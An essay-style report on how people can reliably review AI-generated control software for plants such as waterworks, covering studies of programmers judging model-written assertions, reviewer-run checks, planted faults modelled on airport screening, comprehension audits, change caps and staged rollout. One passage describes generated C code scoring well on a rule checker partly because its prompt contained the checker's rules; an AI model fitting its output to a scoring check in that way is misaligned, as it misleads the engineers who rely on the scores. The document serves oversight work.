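The same tendency appears among programmers. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion, which is a line of code that checks whether the result is right. The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions and 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. One incorrect assertion was meant to compare every pair of numbers in a list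 but skipped pairs with equal values.

Written explanations of the assertions did not help overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgements than good ones, and made programmers more confident than no explanation did. A company that sends its approver a generated specification with a generated explanation should therefore not expect the explanation to reveal the errors.

Human review catches specification errors that a proof cannot. *AuXSpec* (2026) covers 300 programming problems with formal specifications, 14 of which contained errors. Human reviewers alone found nine of these. For all nine, a computer had already proved that an executable version of the specification agreed with the formal one, but both were wrong.

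The results are compatible, because the 14 errors are not a measure of how many an average reader would miss. They suggest that the approver should do more than read. As in a code review, the engineer could list everything that should stop the reservoir pump before opening the model's table. An engineer who has to write the list can't passively agree with it. The specification should include the source drawing or data sheet for every number, such as a trip level.

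This approach moves the approver's work earlier and may add to it, because someone must describe cases that programmers used to settle while writing the code. The remaining errors are also harder to notice. If nobody lists a low reservoir as a case, the code, tests and proofs can all be consistent with one another and the pump can still run dry.

### Checks that the reviewer can run

In most generation pipelines, the agent or its developers decide which checks run and when. The reviewer gets a finished test report, which may not cover a case such as a tank's level sensor sticking at 25 percent. A reviewer who can force the sensor input to that value and watch the pump output can see what happens in seconds.

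The car-parts supplier AUMOVIO and Amazon Web Services tried a simple version of this idea. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes their coding assistant for car software in C and C++, which has separate tools to generate, edit and verify code. The agent can call the verify tool, but developers can also run it on any code at any time. The team reasoned that the model that wrote a piece of code is badly placed to judge whether it needs scrutiny.

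Nine AUMOVIO developers used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks, four of them daily and four rarely, and then filled in a survey. When asked which tool they used most, they chose verify four times, and generate and edit three times each. With ten answers, a lead of one means little, and the team collected no usage data to check the answers. Some developers also ran verify on code that people had written.

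Six of the eight people who compared the assistant's configurations preferred the one that relied on prompts to the one with a specially trained model. In the preferred configuration, the models accessed through an external API answered in 15 to 29 seconds, while the trained models took 85 to 94. Speed was probably part of the reason, and a busy reviewer may skip a slow check.

The weak part was the verify tool, which looked for patterns in the code's text, such as a test for a null pointer before the program uses it. On the coding rules for C, the engineers' own production code had 2.45 violations per function and the best generated code had 1.22. Zinovyeva and colleagues don't conclude that the model wrote better code, because engineers often leave out a local test when another part of the program already guarantees the condition, and the checker counts the omission as a violation. The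 model adds such tests everywhere, which lowers its violation count and can slow the program down. Its prompt also included the rules that the checker used to score it. In C++, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, the engineers' code had the fewest coding violations.

Despite those scores, the developers were cautious, and only one of the nine said that the assistant's code always conformed to the rules. The pilot shows that some developers will use a check they control. The researchers did not compile the generated functions, test them or verify that they met their requirements, so it is unclear whether the developers found more faults.

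Useful tools for reviewing a PLC program would include a comparison with the previous version, a simulator with inputs the reviewer can force, and a model checker that accepts new properties. The results have to expire when the code changes, as they do in SemaPLC, and the checks should not depend on the model that wrote the code, since it would bring the same mistakes to both. Most of the effort would go into building a simulator that resembles the plant. Even then, the simulator won't show how the program handles a stuck sensor unless the reviewer thinks to test for one.

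### Measuring reviewers with planted faults

Airports have measured how well their baggage screeners detect threats for decades, using a method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. The screener gets feedback at once. If the threat was artificial, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the added picture, because the bag could also contain a real threat.

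A company could do the same with control programs:

1. An engineer who knows the plant copies a program that is waiting for review and puts a realistic fault into the copy, for example by removing `ReservoirLow`.
2. The copy enters the reviewer's normal queue.
3. After the verdict, the system reveals the planted fault and gives the reviewer the real program.
4. The loading tool accepts only the reviewed original, which it recognises by its hash, so the faulty copy can't reach a controller.

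Planting faults gives reviewers practice as well as providing a measurement. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, and a reviewer may meet only one dangerous program a year. Planting one fault a week adds about 50 chances a year to find a fault or learn from missing one.

#### How many faults it takes

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport, to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects skill rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners found fewer than 90 percent of the images on average.

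A value of 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for judging a group. Where the score has consequences for a person, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The formula they use for predicting reliability is:

```
new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

Here r is the current reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. If a test with 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 390.

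The scores also predicted how well screeners caught real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them, which is good evidence that artificial threats measure a real skill. An earlier study, Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), found that scores were less consistent when the images were too easy. It compared screeners' scores on even and odd days. For cabin baggage, where screeners found almost every image, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. For checked baggage, which had harder images, it reached 0.70 in a month and exceeded 0.9 after six.

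Nobody knows whether 100 is also the right number for people who review control programs. A simpler calculation shows how uncertain a small test is. Suppose a reviewer finds half of the planted faults and meets one fault a week:

| Planted faults | Plausible range for the reviewer's true rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24–76% | 10 weeks |
| 20 | 30–70% | 5 months |
| 100 | 40–60% | 2 years |
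| 400 | 45–55% | 8 years |

Ten faults are therefore enough to justify talking with a reviewer, but not to make a decision about their job. In five weeks, a company with 20 reviewers could estimate the rate for the whole group to within about 10 percentage points.

Planting faults fails if the faults are unrealistic. Reviewers may learn to spot a missing `NOT` because someone keeps planting it, and still overlook faults in interlocks. A language model can produce faults to plant with little effort, but they will tend to be the kinds typical of models, so incident reports and operators are better sources. The company must also count how often reviewers reject sound code, because someone who rejects everything will find every planted fault. Among the cabin screeners whom Hofer and Schwaninger studied, the rate of alarms when no artificial threat was present ranged from 0 to 19 percent.

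Each planted fault takes an engineer's time to prepare and a reviewer's time to find. If one program in ten contains a planted fault, reviewing takes roughly 10 percent longer, plus the time for the second reading of the original. Airports plant threats in only 1 to 4 percent of bags, but screeners see far more bags in a shift than an engineer sees programs in a year.

### Asking approvers to explain the change

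Planted faults test whether a reviewer notices problems, and an oral examination can test whether the reviewer understands the program at all. Bodkin and colleagues propose such examinations, which they call comprehension audits, for companies that develop AI and let it write much of their code.

Independent auditors pick a piece of work and study it without telling the people responsible. They call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to prepare. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use software to find and display the work, but not to produce answers. At least one person has to answer each important question adequately, and the auditors look for evidence that the team already understood the work when they approved it.

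The audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and the team can appeal. After a failure, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until someone understands it. Repeated failures can lead to the withdrawal of earlier releases. The consequences fall on the organisation, and Bodkin and colleagues want to rule out disciplinary action against individuals, partly so that the audit doesn't create another scapegoat.

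Auditors don't need to examine every change to discover that understanding has broken down. If a fraction f of randomly chosen audits would fail, the chance of at least one failure in n audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

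Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company 150 hours. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, far too many for a waterworks that changes one pump program. No company has tried the audits yet, and the team says its grading rules are immature.

A plant could use a much smaller version. Before signing, the approver of the reservoir pump program would spend 15 minutes with a colleague who asks what happens if the valve's limit switch sticks at "open", or if the PLC restarts during a transfer. The colleague could then run each case in a simulator and compare the result with the approver's prediction. A wrong prediction is an objective failure, however confidently the approver explained it. Bodkin and colleagues accept knowledge spread over a team, but here the approver would have to answer alone because only one person signs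 for the plant.

The questioner should also ask which dangerous situations the program ignores, because an approver may correctly predict what every line does and still not think of an empty reservoir. The questioner has to be a second person who knows the plant, and a small utility may have only one such person. It could borrow someone from a neighbouring utility or have the contractor's engineer ask the questions, though a contractor who wants the job finished may ask easy ones.

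### Limiting the rate of change

All these measures take reviewers' time, so they fail if code keeps arriving faster than reviewers can check it. A company can cap submissions by working out how many hours it has for careful review and accepting only as much code as can be reviewed in that time. When the queue is full, the submission tool rejects new changes, so the engineer who generates the code has to decide which ones matter most.

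The European Union similarly limits the workload of individual airport security screeners, who may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. However, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little was known about how performance changes over time. The rule shows that a regulator can set such a limit, but it can't be used to judge how long an engineer can read ladder logic.

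Estimated review time is a better unit for the cap than the number of changes or lines, as long as the person who wants the change approved doesn't do the estimating. A cap on the number of changes encourages people to combine ten small changes into one large one, while a cap on lines counts a list of signal names the same as an interlock of equal length. The company should also reserve some capacity for urgent repairs and count how often people use it, because the cap no longer works if half of all changes go through as urgent.

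Smaller edits allow the same review capacity to cover more changes. When an engineer asks for a ten-second delay, the tool can reject a result that alters anything unrelated to the delay. This rule would have stopped the new program at the flooded pumping station, because `FloatHigh` had disappeared from a line that should only have gained a timer. A fifth of the HSE incidents started with a change after commissioning, which gives some support for limiting changes, but the incidents don't show how many accidents plants avoided by making changes.

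#### Deploying in stages

A company with many similar sites can also limit the damage from a bad approval. A water utility with 12 pumping stations could first run the new program in shadow mode, in which it reads the real sensors while the old program keeps control of the pumps. Engineers compare the two sets of commands and explain every difference. The new program then takes over one station with a technician present, and the others follow in groups.

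Shadow mode tests the new program only under the conditions that occur during the trial. If a fault appears only during an event that happens on average once a year at each station, a 30-day trial at one station has an 8 percent chance of exposing it. Running all 12 stations in shadow mode for the same period raises the chance to 63 percent. Few utilities would wait long enough to see a sensor stick during a storm, so someone still has to create that case in a test. The new program also doesn't affect the water in shadow mode, so the trial can't show how the plant would respond to its commands.

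Before the start, the utility needs to write a rule for each stage on when to return to the old program. It could return after any demand on a safety function, or whenever an operator has to take over by hand. The utility must keep the old program, its settings and its stored values, and practise the return, because a pump that was running under one program may restart unexpectedly under the other.

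Restoring the old program is a weaker remedy in a plant than at a web company, where most users will never notice the problem, because it does not undo physical damage. A utility can restore a pump program in minutes, but that does not remove sewage that has already flooded a cellar. Staged deployment is therefore most useful for faults that give some warning, such as a pump that starts too often, and least useful for a breaker that opens at the wrong moment.

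### What the measures cost and who has tried them

| Measure | Main cost | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written safety functions, separate from ordinary control | A few days of programming per project | Long-standing practice on control software |
| People approve requirements and tests | More work before coding starts | CERN checks PLC code against approved matrices; other trials used Python |
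| Checks under the reviewer's control | A realistic simulator | Nine developers of car software |
| Planted faults | About a tenth more review time | Airports, for many years |
| Comprehension audits | About 45 auditor hours each in the full version | None |
| Caps on changes | Slower delivery | Software developers have suggested them |
| Staged deployment | Weeks of waiting, and staff on site | Factory and site tests are an older form of it |

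Apart from separation and the older test stages, none of these measures has a published record of reducing dangerous faults in generated control software. A company can still use their costs to decide which to adopt first. A waterworks with one control engineer can keep models out of its safety programs, insist on small edits and write down what should stop each pump, all within its existing budget, and if one of these measures doesn't help, it will mostly have wasted some time.

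Planted faults and full audits suit organisations that review hundreds of programs a year, such as equipment vendors and the contractors that build control systems. Their customers depend on those reviews without seeing them. A utility could require its contractor, by contract, to report how many planted faults its reviewers found, how many they missed and how long they had for each program.
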